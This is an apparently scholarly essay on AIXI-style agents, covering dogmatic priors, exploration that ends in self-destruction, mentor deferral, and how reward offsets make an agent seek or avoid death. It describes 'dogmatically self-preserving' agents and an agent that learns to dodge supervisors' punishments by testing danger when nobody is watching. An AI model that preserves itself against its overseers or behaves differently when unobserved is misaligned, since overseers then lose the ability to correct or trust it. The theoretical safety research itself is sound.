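ν and ξ predict equally well while the agent follows π, so their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Deviating is worth 0 if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth its expected value under ξ. AIXI therefore follows π as long as this value exceeds ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation from the policy π leads to hell, so it will keep following π as long as π earns more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this belief a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, a task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

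A prior of this kind comes from an unusual choice of universal computer, but the bias can be small when measured in bits. The dogmatic computer can run any of the ordinary one's programs with only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Leike and Hutter consider such computers unnatural, but they have no general test for naturalness. One could require that each computer be able to simulate some reference computer with a short program, but then which computers count as natural would depend on the choice of reference.

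A fully dogmatic prior is unlikely to arise by accident, because it has to be designed to protect one particular policy. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that learning will not correct such a prior. The agent can learn to perfectly predict the results of its own actions without ever finding out that the threat was false.

Leike and Hutter identify two exceptions. The first is an agent that cares only about the next reward, which no threat of hell can deter. The second is an agent that considers only Markov decision processes (environments whose next state depends only on the current state and action) in which every state can be reached from every other. No mistake is final in those environments, so the agent can't believe in a permanent hell. If it also looks further and further ahead as it ages, its policy becomes as good as the best one.

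The problem may be worse for the embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues study, which treat their own actions as part of the universe they predict. AIXI's choice of action never changes its weights, but an embedded agent can take its own deviation from a policy as strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and any environment, there are beliefs that make that policy the agent's best response. They call overcoming such beliefs while exploring safely an open challenge.

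### Agents that try everything

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized its estimated value. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1. AIXI is not strongly asymptotically optimal, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that is, provided it plans only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from exploring.

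Cohen and colleagues prove that this guarantee has a severe drawback. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching the maximum. Under this assumption, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops returning to recognisable situations in which some computable policy would have at least a fixed chance of causing it within a fixed number of steps.

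If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer do anything fatal. The theorem does not depend on a particular definition of destruction, which could mean that all later rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts.

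The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that a certain kind of situation keeps recurring, but the agent tries some policy in it only a finite number of times.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries the policy one more time, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent in that environment would have the same history and would keep passing up a value of 1. Because the true environment has no heaven, the agent's own value would stay below 1 by some fixed amount, so the agent would not be asymptotically optimal there.
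4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable policy infinitely often in every recurring situation. If one of these policies has at least a chance δ of destroying it, the probability of surviving n tries is at most (1 − δ)^n, which goes to zero.

Here, the untested possibility of heaven makes the agent try everything, whereas under the dogmatic prior, an untested threat of hell stopped it from ever deviating.

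The gambling example shows how Thompson sampling, an exploration method that Cohen and colleagues discuss, differs from AIXI. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If it starts with a weight of 0.75 on the dangerous world, it will draw the harmless world at least a quarter of the time, and gamble whenever it does. If gambling is harmless, the agent finds this out, but in the dangerous world it eventually dies with probability 1. AIXI with the same hypotheses and weights would never gamble.

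The no-heaven assumption is fairly mild. It allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often, as long as the agent cannot get close to it for most of the future it cares about. Cohen and colleagues say that the known asymptotically optimal agents are eventually destroyed or incapacitated even without the assumption. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so an agent that explores very slowly could last a long time.

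Such an agent can die without violating the optimality guarantee, which compares it only with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap, the best policy does no better. Leike and Hutter had already criticised a weaker version of this standard because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where the optimal policy is simple and the rewards are poor.

In the comments on Cohen's post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asks why one should not prefer Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI, which may sensibly decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen replies that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. The dogmatic priors support his reply. AIXI doesn't have to try everything, but it won't necessarily take the right risks.

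Rohin Shah objects in the same discussion that some exploration can be safe. A person can try a new food without knowing whether they will like it because they are confident it will not kill them. This describes well how people explore, and the theorem does not rule it out for an agent that gives up the guarantee of optimality. But such an agent has to be right about which untried actions are harmless, and it cannot check this if it always plays safe.

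### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps one set of weights over possible environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. The more it expects to learn by letting the mentor choose its actions for a while, the more likely it is to do so. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would.

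If Mentee looks only a bounded distance ahead, then with probability 1 its chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and its policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, possibly more valuable. The chance of deferring goes to zero because Mentee's prior leaves it only a finite amount of information to gain.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that give −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two other exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was small, and a human supervisor would rarely know where every trap is, as this mentor did.

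Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself at a step where it pursues reward. Suppose Mentee faces the gambling example with a weight of 0.65 on danger and a mentor who never gambles. It learns to predict that the mentor will play safe. But it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it does not treat the mentor's restraint as evidence of danger. Mentee gambles the first time it acts for itself. If it dies, the theorem about its value still holds, because a mentor who took over after its death could do no better.

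*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this by making the agent cautious at every step. The agent considers its most probable environments, adding them until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, and chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among them is highest. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case. As with Mentee, the deferrals fade away and the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's.

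If the agent's class of environments is suitably limited, its designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds even for kinds of failure that the designers cannot define.

With β = 0.95, such an agent would not choose to gamble in the example until its weight on danger fell below 5%. Starting from 65%, that would take 16 survived gambles, all chosen by the mentor. In the dangerous world, the agent would have less than a 3% chance of surviving all 16. The same caution would keep the agent from gambling in the harmless world if its mentor never gambled.

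*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) deliberately uses the fear of hell, meaning the lowest possible reward, −L, forever, as a safety device. An agent with an open-minded prior cannot rule out that an event it has never seen would lead to hell, so it assigns a lower value to any history in which such an event has just occurred. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and L is 100, even a 1% belief that hell will follow outweighs anything the agent could gain. A mentor does the exploring, and the expected number of exploratory steps in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) · log T, so their share of all steps goes to zero.

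Unlike the other three agents, the agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not depend on a prior over environments. It tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. It never observes those chances, and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

Standard guarantees for learning agents are too weak here because they only require the average error to go to zero. An agent that makes a thousand mistakes in a million steps has an average error of 0.1%, but its first mistake might be fatal. Plaut and colleagues require any excess of the agent's total chance of catastrophe over the mentor's to go to zero as the planned number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same standard.

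Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. An agent can avoid this if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Its extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks for help then both go to zero.

Plaut and colleagues replace the prior with an assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The agent does not need to know exactly how situations resemble each other, but there must be some way of describing them that makes the assumption true. If an action is safe in one situation and fatal in another that looks identical to the agent, the mentor's advice about the first could kill the agent in the second.

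## How the scale of reward decides whether the agent avoids death

An agent can be almost certain that it will survive and still have no preference for surviving. The results so far concern the agent's beliefs about danger, but how it acts on them depends on its rewards. The simplest case is AIμ, which already knows the true environment. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ avoids certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

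### When death is certain and immediate

Both proofs use the fact that certain death has a value of 0. Suppose action a′ after history h is sure to end the interaction, so L_μ(h, a′) = 1. Every percept then has probability 0 and adds nothing to the recursive value function, so V(h, a′) = 0, whatever the rewards are.

Theorem 7 states that if rewards are bounded and non-negative, AIμ will not take a′. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0. Because no reward is negative, that value must be positive. AIμ picks the action with the highest value, so it will not pick a′, whose value is 0. The assumption excludes only situations where the agent has nothing to gain, for example because every action is fatal.

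If rewards are bounded and negative, AIμ will take a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Any other action has some chance of producing a percept, which brings a negative reward that no later reward can offset. Its value is therefore less than 0, the value of a fatal action.

The rewards in Theorem 8 must be strictly negative. Martin and colleagues also describe the result as applying to rewards between −1 and 0, but that range includes 0. An action that led to a reward of 0 forever would have the same value as death, so AIμ could choose either.

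Neither theorem covers an agent whose rewards can have both signs, but the same reasoning applies. Death always has a value of exactly 0 for AIμ, so with such rewards it takes a fatal action if every alternative has a negative value and refuses it if some alternative has a positive value. Its choice can change as its prospects change. Martin and colleagues begin their paper by quoting David Hume's essay on suicide, in which he says that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation.

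### Why adding a constant matters

Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward turns the agent of Theorem 7 into the agent of Theorem 8. Such a change normally makes no difference. If a shop adds one pound to every price on a menu, a customer who will order exactly one dish has no reason to choose a different one. Leike notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding any constant doesn't change which policies are best, provided that the environment is a proper measure.

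The unrolled form of the value function shows what happens without that condition. If every reward r becomes r + d, the value of a policy becomes

V_new = V_old + d · S

where S is the expected share of its future that the agent lives to see, with each step weighted by its discount:

S = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_(k ≥ t) γ_k · P(the percept at step k arrives)

In a proper measure, the agent receives a percept at every step, so S = 1 for every policy and all values shift by the same amount. In an environment with missing probability, S is smaller for policies that risk an earlier death, so a positive d rewards the agent for being alive and a negative d penalizes it.

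In the "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 or ends the interaction, with equal chances. Always choosing action 1 has S = 1, and always choosing action 2 has S = 1/3. Shifting both rewards has the following effect:

| Constant added to both rewards | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 | Better policy |
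|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 3.67 | Action 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | Action 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | Action 2 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 | Action 2 |

The agent's preference changes when the constant passes −0.5, while both rewards are still positive. The agent's response to certain death depends on the sign of the rewards, but when death is only probable, its response depends on how far the rewards are from 0 compared with the differences between them.

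Adding a large positive constant to every reward makes survival outweigh almost everything else in the agent's choices. If the rewards originally run from 0 to 1 and we add 1,000 to each, the original rewards can change the value of a policy by at most 1, so the agent will give up all of them to raise S by more than 0.001. Martin and colleagues call such an agent "dogmatically self-preserving". Adding a large negative constant makes the agent choose whatever keeps its expected life as short as possible.

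Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward range determines how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself, and they tentatively propose a safety device based on agents that end themselves. But the nominal range alone doesn't determine this. Dividing the rewards of the agent above by 1,001 puts those rewards between about 0.999 and 1 without changing any of its choices. An agent described as having "rewards between 0 and 1" may therefore treat survival as one consideration among many, or as nearly the only one.

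*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) gives a simpler illustration. A gambler should never quit a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0. A gambler who had to play forever would play both machines the same way. The one-dollar difference in payouts matters only because the gambler can quit, and quitting pays 0 in both cases.

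### When death is delayed or only probable

Theorem 7 covers only death at the next step, so an agent with non-negative rewards may still choose an action that is sure to kill it later. Suppose an agent can have 0.5 per step forever, or 1 per step for n steps followed by certain death, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The safe path has a total discounted reward of 5. The fatal path has 4.7 if n is 6 and 5.2 if n is 7, so AIμ chooses the fatal path when n is 7, even though it knows that path will kill it.

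The theorems also don't determine how much risk the agent will accept. Suppose that action 2 in the perilous environment gives a reward of R instead of 2. Always choosing it is then worth R/3, so the agent accepts an even chance of death at every step if R is more than 3. This threshold depends on the agent's patience. Here, each step counts half as much as the one before. If it counted 0.9 times as much, R would have to exceed 11, and at 0.99 it would have to exceed 101. The threshold rises because future rewards make up most of what a patient agent loses by dying.

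Reversing the signs of all the rewards reverses the signs of these values. If the safe action gives a reward of −1 per step, an agent with the original discounting will accept a reward as low as −3 per step for an even chance of ending the interaction at each step. If the risky action's reward is lower than that, the agent will choose to live, although all its rewards are negative. Theorem 8 does not rule this out because no available action is certain to be fatal.

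AIXI is never certain that an action will kill it, because its mixture always includes environments in which the next percept arrives. If its rewards are negative, it may have to search for a way to die, and each attempt it survives makes that action look safer. The gambling example from the discussion of untested risks can illustrate this if playing safe brings −0.5 per step and gambling brings −1, with the same 20% risk in the dangerous world and the same discount factor of 0.9.

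Always playing safe is worth −5. If the agent gives the dangerous world a weight of w, gambling once and then playing safe forever is worth

(1 − 0.2 · w) · (−1 + 0.9 · (−5)) = −5.5 · (1 − 0.2 · w)

This is better than −5 if w is above 5/11, or about 0.45. An agent that starts with w = 0.75 will gamble up to six times. If it survives them all, w has fallen to 0.44, and the agent plays safe from then on. In the dangerous world, 26% of such agents survive to this point. They would have done better to continue, since always gambling there is worth −2.86. They stop seeking death because their belief that they will survive has grown, even though their rewards still make death the better outcome.

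### The result depends on what missing probability means

The value of death stays fixed at 0 only if the missing probability represents an ending. An example, not taken from the papers, shows how the other readings differ. A safe action is worth 0.5. A risky action has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent and is worth 0.8 if the agent survives. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible future is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the safe action worth −0.5, surviving the risky action worth −0.2, and the worst possible future worth −1.

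| How the agent treats the missing half | Risky action, original rewards (safe action: 0.5) | Risky action, after subtracting 1 (safe action: −0.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As death, worth 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Changes from safe to risky |
| As the worst possible outcome | 0.4 | −0.6 | Safe both times |
| By normalisation, which ignores it | 0.8 | −0.2 | Risky both times |

With the original rewards, an agent that assigns death a value of 0 and an agent that assumes the worst are indistinguishable, because both value the risky action 0.1 below the safe one. When 1 is subtracted from every reward, the agent that assumes the worst still values the risky action 0.1 below the safe one, but the agent that assigns death a value of 0 now values it 0.4 above.

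The shift does not affect the other two readings, because they replace the semimeasure with proper probability distributions. Normalisation produces one such distribution, so Leike's condition holds. The worst-case reading, the Choquet integral, takes the lowest expected value across a set of such distributions. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers each expected value by 1, so the minimum also falls by 1.

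The shift need not affect the choices of an agent that treats the missing probability as death. Martin and colleagues point out that a designer can add an explicit death-state and choose its reward. If that reward shifts with all the others, the agent's choices stay the same. In the example, the death-state's reward would go from 0 to −1, and the risky action would be worth 0.4 before the shift and −0.6 after it, as it is for the agent that assumes the worst. The reversal in Theorem 8 therefore happens because the shift leaves out the reward for death, which is easy to overlook when it is only implicit.

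For AIXI, whose mixture is a semimeasure, the usual convention of rewards between 0 and 1 ensures that no outcome is worse than death. Leike calls the convention "not very restrictive", which is true for proper measures but not for AIXI's mixture.

### Losing the past as well as the future

All of this uses the recursive value function. Hutter's earlier definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon used the iterative value function, under which an agent that dies loses even the reward it has already earned.

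*On the Computability of AIXI* constructs an environment in which the recursive and iterative functions rank the agent's first two options differently. Action α gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction. Action β gives a small reward ε and lets the interaction continue forever with no further reward. Under the recursive function, α is better. Under the iterative function, α is worth 0, so β is better however small ε is. If ε is 0.001, an agent that follows the iterative function gives up 99.9% of the available reward.

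Leike and Hutter describe the iterative function as conditioning on surviving forever. The function gives weight only to histories that never end, in proportion to their probability, so any chance of dying reduces the weight given to everything the agent might earn. Conditioning normally also means dividing by the probability of the condition, which the iterative function does not do. An agent that divided would ignore danger, as it does under normalisation.

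The iterative function can therefore produce a stronger aversion to death than the recursive one. The path that gives a reward of 1 at each of seven steps and then kills the agent has an iterative value of 0, and would even if death came after a million steps. In a world with a constant 10% risk of death at every step, the chance of surviving forever is 0, so every policy has an iterative value of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The recursive function still ranks policies by the reward the agent can expect to collect before it dies.

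The iterative function also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example with α and β, α gives a reward of 0 and ends, while β gives a long series of rewards close to −1. The agent that uses the iterative function then switches from β to α, while the one that uses the recursive function chooses α before and after the change.

Leike and Hutter adopted the recursive function because they wanted a version of AIXI that a program could approximate, which the iterative function does not generally allow for an infinite horizon. They explicitly decline to enter the philosophical debate about whether an environment can end. Their proof for the recursive function requires non-negative rewards, so that the expected total can only rise as the agent plans further ahead. AIXI's indifference to everything about its death except its own lost rewards is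 thus partly a by-product of making it approximable.

### Choosing what an ending is worth

Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function u, which assigns a number to every possible history, both finite and infinite. A finite history is one that ended. The value of a policy is the expected utility

V = ∫ u dP

where P is the ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories that corresponds to the agent's semimeasure. Under the death reading, the designer has to say what each ending is worth, because the formula needs a number for it.

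Standard AIXI is the special case in which the utility of a history is the sum of its discounted rewards. When a history ends, no more rewards are added to the sum. Adding a constant to the *utility* of every history changes no choice, since P is a proper distribution. But subtracting 1 from every *reward* can change choices, because it lowers the utility of longer histories more. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it lowers the utility of an endless history by 1 and that of a history that ends after two steps by 3/4, but it doesn't change the utility of a history that ends before the first reward.

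A designer who wants endings to have some other value can add a term for them. For a history h that ends after n steps, one simple choice is

u(h) = γ_1 · r_1 + … + γ_n · r_n + d(h) · Γ_(n+1)

The agent then treats an ending as if it received the reward d(h) at every later step. If d(h) is the same for all histories, this reproduces a death-state with that reward. But d(h) can also depend on what happened before the end. For a delivery robot, d(h) might be 0 if the parcel is still on board and 0.6 if the robot has delivered it. If the robot can earn 0.5 per step by waiting, it would avoid certain immediate death before the delivery and prefer it afterwards.

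In general, such an agent accepts certain immediate death if d(h) is higher than the value of its best alternative, and refuses it if d(h) is lower. Theorems 7 and 8 are the special cases in which d(h) is always 0 and all the rewards are on one side of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter limit the designer to continuous utility functions, which means that as a history grows longer, the utilities of all its possible continuations and endings must approach a single value. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, there is no discounting, and the agent's only reward is 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. The agent must take the action eventually to get the reward, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

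A fixed bonus for dying would cause the same problem. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a fatal action adds 1 to the agent's total discounted reward no matter when the agent takes it. Dying after n steps gives a total of (1 − 2^(−n)) + 1, which rises towards 2 as n grows, while living forever gives only 1. The agent should therefore die eventually, but waiting another step always increases its total. The formula above avoids this because it multiplies d(h) by the remaining discount weight, so the value of an ending shrinks as time passes. If d(h) is bounded, the utility function is continuous.

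This approach makes explicit a choice that is hidden in standard AIXI, but it offers no guidance on what to choose. It still depends on the assumption that missing probability represents an ending, which Wyeth and Hutter doubt.

### Is there a natural zero?

Alexander and Hutter study environments that can punish agents as well as reward them. They start from Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's total reward over all suitable computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter allowed rewards between 0 and 1, but Alexander and Hutter also allow negative rewards, down to −1.

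One can turn rewards into punishments by subtracting 1 from each or by reversing their signs. Alexander and Hutter prefer to reverse the signs because their measure adds up rewards without discounting and requires every total to lie between −1 and 1. Reversing the signs keeps the totals in that range, whereas subtracting 1 at every step of an endless interaction would send them to minus infinity.

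The *dual* of an environment is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent acts as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. If an agent earns a total of V in an environment, its dual earns −V in the dual environment. One can construct universal computers on which every environment is exactly as complex as its dual, by starting each program with a keyword that states whether positive numbers are rewards or punishments. On these computers, an agent that ignores its rewards has an intelligence of exactly 0, because whatever it gains by luck in one environment it loses in the dual.

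The environments in this measure are all proper measures, so the interaction never ends and the theorems do not directly concern death. But the symmetry carries over to semimeasures with the recursive value function, because missing probability contributes 0 to the value and 0 stays the same when its sign is reversed. Subtracting a constant would break the symmetry.

This has a consequence for AIXI that Alexander and Hutter do not draw. Suppose AIXI's rewards lie between −1 and 1, and its prior gives every environment the same weight as its dual. Then, before the first percept, the dual of a policy with value V under the mixture has value −V. The best policy therefore has a value of at least 0, and more than 0 if any policy has a nonzero value. So AIXI would not start out preferring death, which has a value of 0, to every other prospect. A policy that ignored its rewards would also have a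 value of 0.

The symmetry disappears once percepts arrive. After a long series of punishments, environments that punish the agent whatever it does may have most of the weight. The best available policy may then have a negative value, and AIXI would prefer death. A symmetric prior makes 0 a neutral starting point for an agent that knows nothing, but it does not determine which outcomes in an actual task should count as better than 0. A designer who raises or lowers all the rewards by the same amount still changes what the agent will do to stay alive.

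## Whether the agent can know that it can be destroyed

An agent that values its future percepts will protect its hardware only if it predicts that damage to the hardware would end them. Martin and colleagues define death in terms of percepts alone, so their definition does not specify which physical events cause it. Critics argue that AIXI, which treats itself as outside its world, might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem.

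### The argument about the anvil

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, presents the argument as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. It has five steps.

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in actions and puts out percepts. AIXI is not one of them, because it is incomputable. A computable version called AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, is too big to fit within its own limits.
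2. AIXI can learn how its computer works, for instance from a sensor that scans the transistors. But its equation takes for granted that its future actions will come from maximising expected reward given its past percepts. AIXI has no way to express the idea that the computer does the choosing and might stop.
3. A person who sees a blow to the head kill someone can conclude that a similar blow would kill them too. AIXI does not start from the idea that it is one machine among others, so a crushed twin is just another image from its camera.
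4. AIXI has to predict what follows the anvil from its past percepts, and it favours short programs. Its percepts have never ended before, and a program needs extra instructions to make them end on impact.
5. AIXI therefore underestimates the danger and may try the experiment.

The fourth step needs care because, as Wyeth points out in a comment on Bensinger's essay, standard AIXI does consider histories that end, and an ending could even be its most plausible hypothesis in some cases. The dispute is therefore about how much weight AIXI gives to an ending at the moment of impact.

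Bensinger expects that weight to be small even if one adds programs that halt, or a special symbol for death. His imaginary defender replies that a predictor who sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then zeros forever, which looks a lot like death. Bensinger answers that, unlike this countdown, a robot's observations before it reaches a cliff are a complicated series of ups and downs in which every run of zeros has eventually been followed by a 1.

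A commenter, Cyan, argues that simplicity favours the opposite conclusion, because a program that models physics everywhere would need a special exception to keep producing ordinary percepts after the computer is crushed. Another commenter, itaibn0, replies that any useful hypothesis already treats that computer as special, because it has to specify where in the simulated world to read AIXI's percepts.

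A program that models AIXI's world can read off AIXI's percepts in different ways. If it reads the voltage on certain wires, it will produce noise or a constant signal after an anvil crushes AIXI's robot. If it waits for the camera's next message, it will wait forever, and the percepts end. Once AIXI has learned enough physics to predict what anvils do to other machines, both of these programs should be simpler than one in which its robot survives unharmed. AIXI would then foresee losing its influence, but whether it avoids the anvil depends on the rewards it predicts after the impact. If it predicts that the broken reward sensor will be stuck at its maximum, the anvil would be attractive.

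AIXI also needs a reason to drop the anvil, even if it thinks the danger is low. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.5 per step if it leaves the anvil alone, and thinks that dropping it has a 0.1% chance of ending its percepts and will otherwise change nothing. Dropping the anvil is worth 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995, so AIXI leaves it alone. It would drop the anvil if it expected an average reward above about 0.5005 in the case where the percepts continue.

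Bensinger suggests why an agent might want to destroy its own camera or body. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect to see better without the camera, and if it has found its robot body clumsy, it might expect to lift heavier things without the body. These are guesses about what a very good predictor would conclude, and AIXI could probably learn that losing the camera wouldn't help by watching what happens to other broken cameras.

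### Teaching the agent to be careful

The defender in the dialogue proposes to train AIXI like a child, with small punishments whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn to predict the punishments rather than the danger. If it notices that they come only when someone's hand is near the button, it may test the cliff edge when nobody is there. The training would also cover only the dangers the programmers had thought of. This is a good objection to relying on punishment alone, because AIXI is well suited to learning when its supervisors can punish it.

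Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on drafts of Bensinger's argument. One replied that any learner, including a human, can make a fatal mistake before it has learned that something is dangerous, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. The researcher also saw no real difference between percepts ending and a fixed percept of "black" or "nothing" with a fixed reward, as in the death-state. AIXI can certainly consider that possibility. The researcher thought AIXI might be easier to bring up than a teenager, because it explores no more than its beliefs justify.

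In a reply to another commenter, Bensinger distinguishes mistakes caused by too little data from mistakes caused by a bad prior. Every learner makes the first kind, but he thinks AIXI would also make the second, because its prior makes it less likely to apply to itself what it has learned about other machines.

That seems too strong. A hypothesis that treats all machines alike, including the one that carries AIXI's camera, can be short and gain weight from observation. In the earlier example, the robot that watched others fail raised its estimate of its own risk at first. But AIXI has no guarantee that the evidence will be good enough before it is destroyed.

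itaibn0 describes a case in which the evidence might be good enough. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different cities, which pool their data. Whenever one of them breaks, AIXI receives no more images from that city and can no longer act there. A simple rule covers all these losses, and it predicts that after the last machine breaks AIXI will see nothing and affect nothing. AIXI can learn this rule without any concept of itself. An agent with only one computer would have to learn from the failure of parts, such as a camera or an arm, and it is less obvious that it would extend the pattern to the processor.

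Another commenter, dankane, imagines that AIXI discovers a computer whose outputs always match its own actions. Bensinger agrees that this could happen, but says AIXI would treat the computer as a useful tool and would not expect its own thinking to stop if the computer were damaged. dankane answers that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence over its percepts, which is reason enough to be careful. This answer seems right about AIXI's behaviour, as long as AIXI expects less reward from the percepts it can no longer influence.

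Hutter thinks that the anvil problem will not matter in practice. According to Wyeth's comment under Bensinger's essay, Hutter expects an agent to build a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, as a person sees their own hand holding a pen. Wyeth also reports Hutter's argument that people long believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine anyway.

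But people also feel pain. Those who cannot feel it injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally, and religions that promise an afterlife often forbid suicide. Wyeth replies that engineers could give AIXI an equivalent of pain by lowering its reward when its body is at risk. They would have to choose which sensors trigger the penalty, but they would not have to explain to AIXI what its body is. Hutter's comparison shows that an agent can hold dualist beliefs without destroying itself, but not that the beliefs are harmless on their own, because the people in the comparison could feel pain from birth.

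### An AIXI that checks what it would have done

Wyeth at first disagreed with Hutter about whether AIXI could discover, as humans have, that its thinking is physical. A person whose behaviour changes when surgeons stimulate their brain with electrodes can infer that the brain controls behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter eventually found that they had made different assumptions about how AIXI behaves after taking an action it would not have chosen.

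AIXI is usually defined as the policy with the highest expected reward, which determines its actions only after histories it can produce itself. The natural way to extend the definition to other histories is to take the recorded actions as given and act as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game. The player learns nothing about the game's rules from the friend's bad moves. Likewise, if an electrode makes AIXI's arm move the wrong way, AIXI treats the movement as a chosen action and learns nothing about electrodes.

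Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. It takes the percepts received so far and works out, step by step, what AIXI would have chosen:

a*_t = π_AIXI(a*_1 e_1 … a*_(t−1) e_(t−1))

It then chooses its next action as if its past actions had been a*_1, a*_2 and so on. This version, which one can call off-policy AIXI, acts the same as ordinary AIXI as long as nobody interferes. Recomputing the past makes it slower by a factor of about t, the number of steps so far.

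The two versions can draw opposite conclusions from the same tampering. Suppose AIXI assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that an electrode is harmless, so its arm always moves as chosen. It assigns 1% to the hypothesis that the electrode makes the arm move left or right with equal probability, whatever AIXI chooses. AIXI chooses left, the electrode switches the action to right, and the camera shows the arm moving right.

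| | Ordinary AIXI | Off-policy AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Action it reasons from | Right, as recorded | Left, as recomputed |
| Movement it sees | Right | Right |
| Probability of that movement if the electrode is harmless | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of that movement if the electrode scrambles actions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| New weight on scrambling | 0.5% | 100% |

Ordinary AIXI becomes more confident that the electrode does nothing, because the arm's movement matches the recorded action every time. After ten such steps, it gives a weight of about 0.001% to the hypothesis that the electrode scrambles its actions. Off-policy AIXI detects the tampering the first time the arm's movement differs from the action it chose.

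Wyeth's theorem makes this exact. Let f be a rule that gives the probability that a chosen action turns into some other executed action, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let μ_f be the environment that contains both the original environment μ and the tampering. It takes the chosen action, alters it according to f, passes the result to μ, and returns μ's percept. Then for every sequence of percepts,

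P(e_1 … e_t | off-policy AIXI in μ, with tampering f) = P(e_1 … e_t | AIXI in μ_f, without tampering)

AIXI breaks ties in a fixed way, so its choices depend only on the percepts. After the same percepts, both agents choose the same action, and the same chain of events turns that action into the next percept. The probabilities therefore agree at every step.

The two agents also earn the same expected reward. Wyeth takes this to mean that off-policy AIXI deals optimally with any tampering that a program could describe. "Optimally" here means as well as AIXI would do in μ_f, so off-policy AIXI shares AIXI's weaknesses. If a dogmatic prior stops AIXI from learning in μ_f, it will also stop off-policy AIXI from learning about the tampering.

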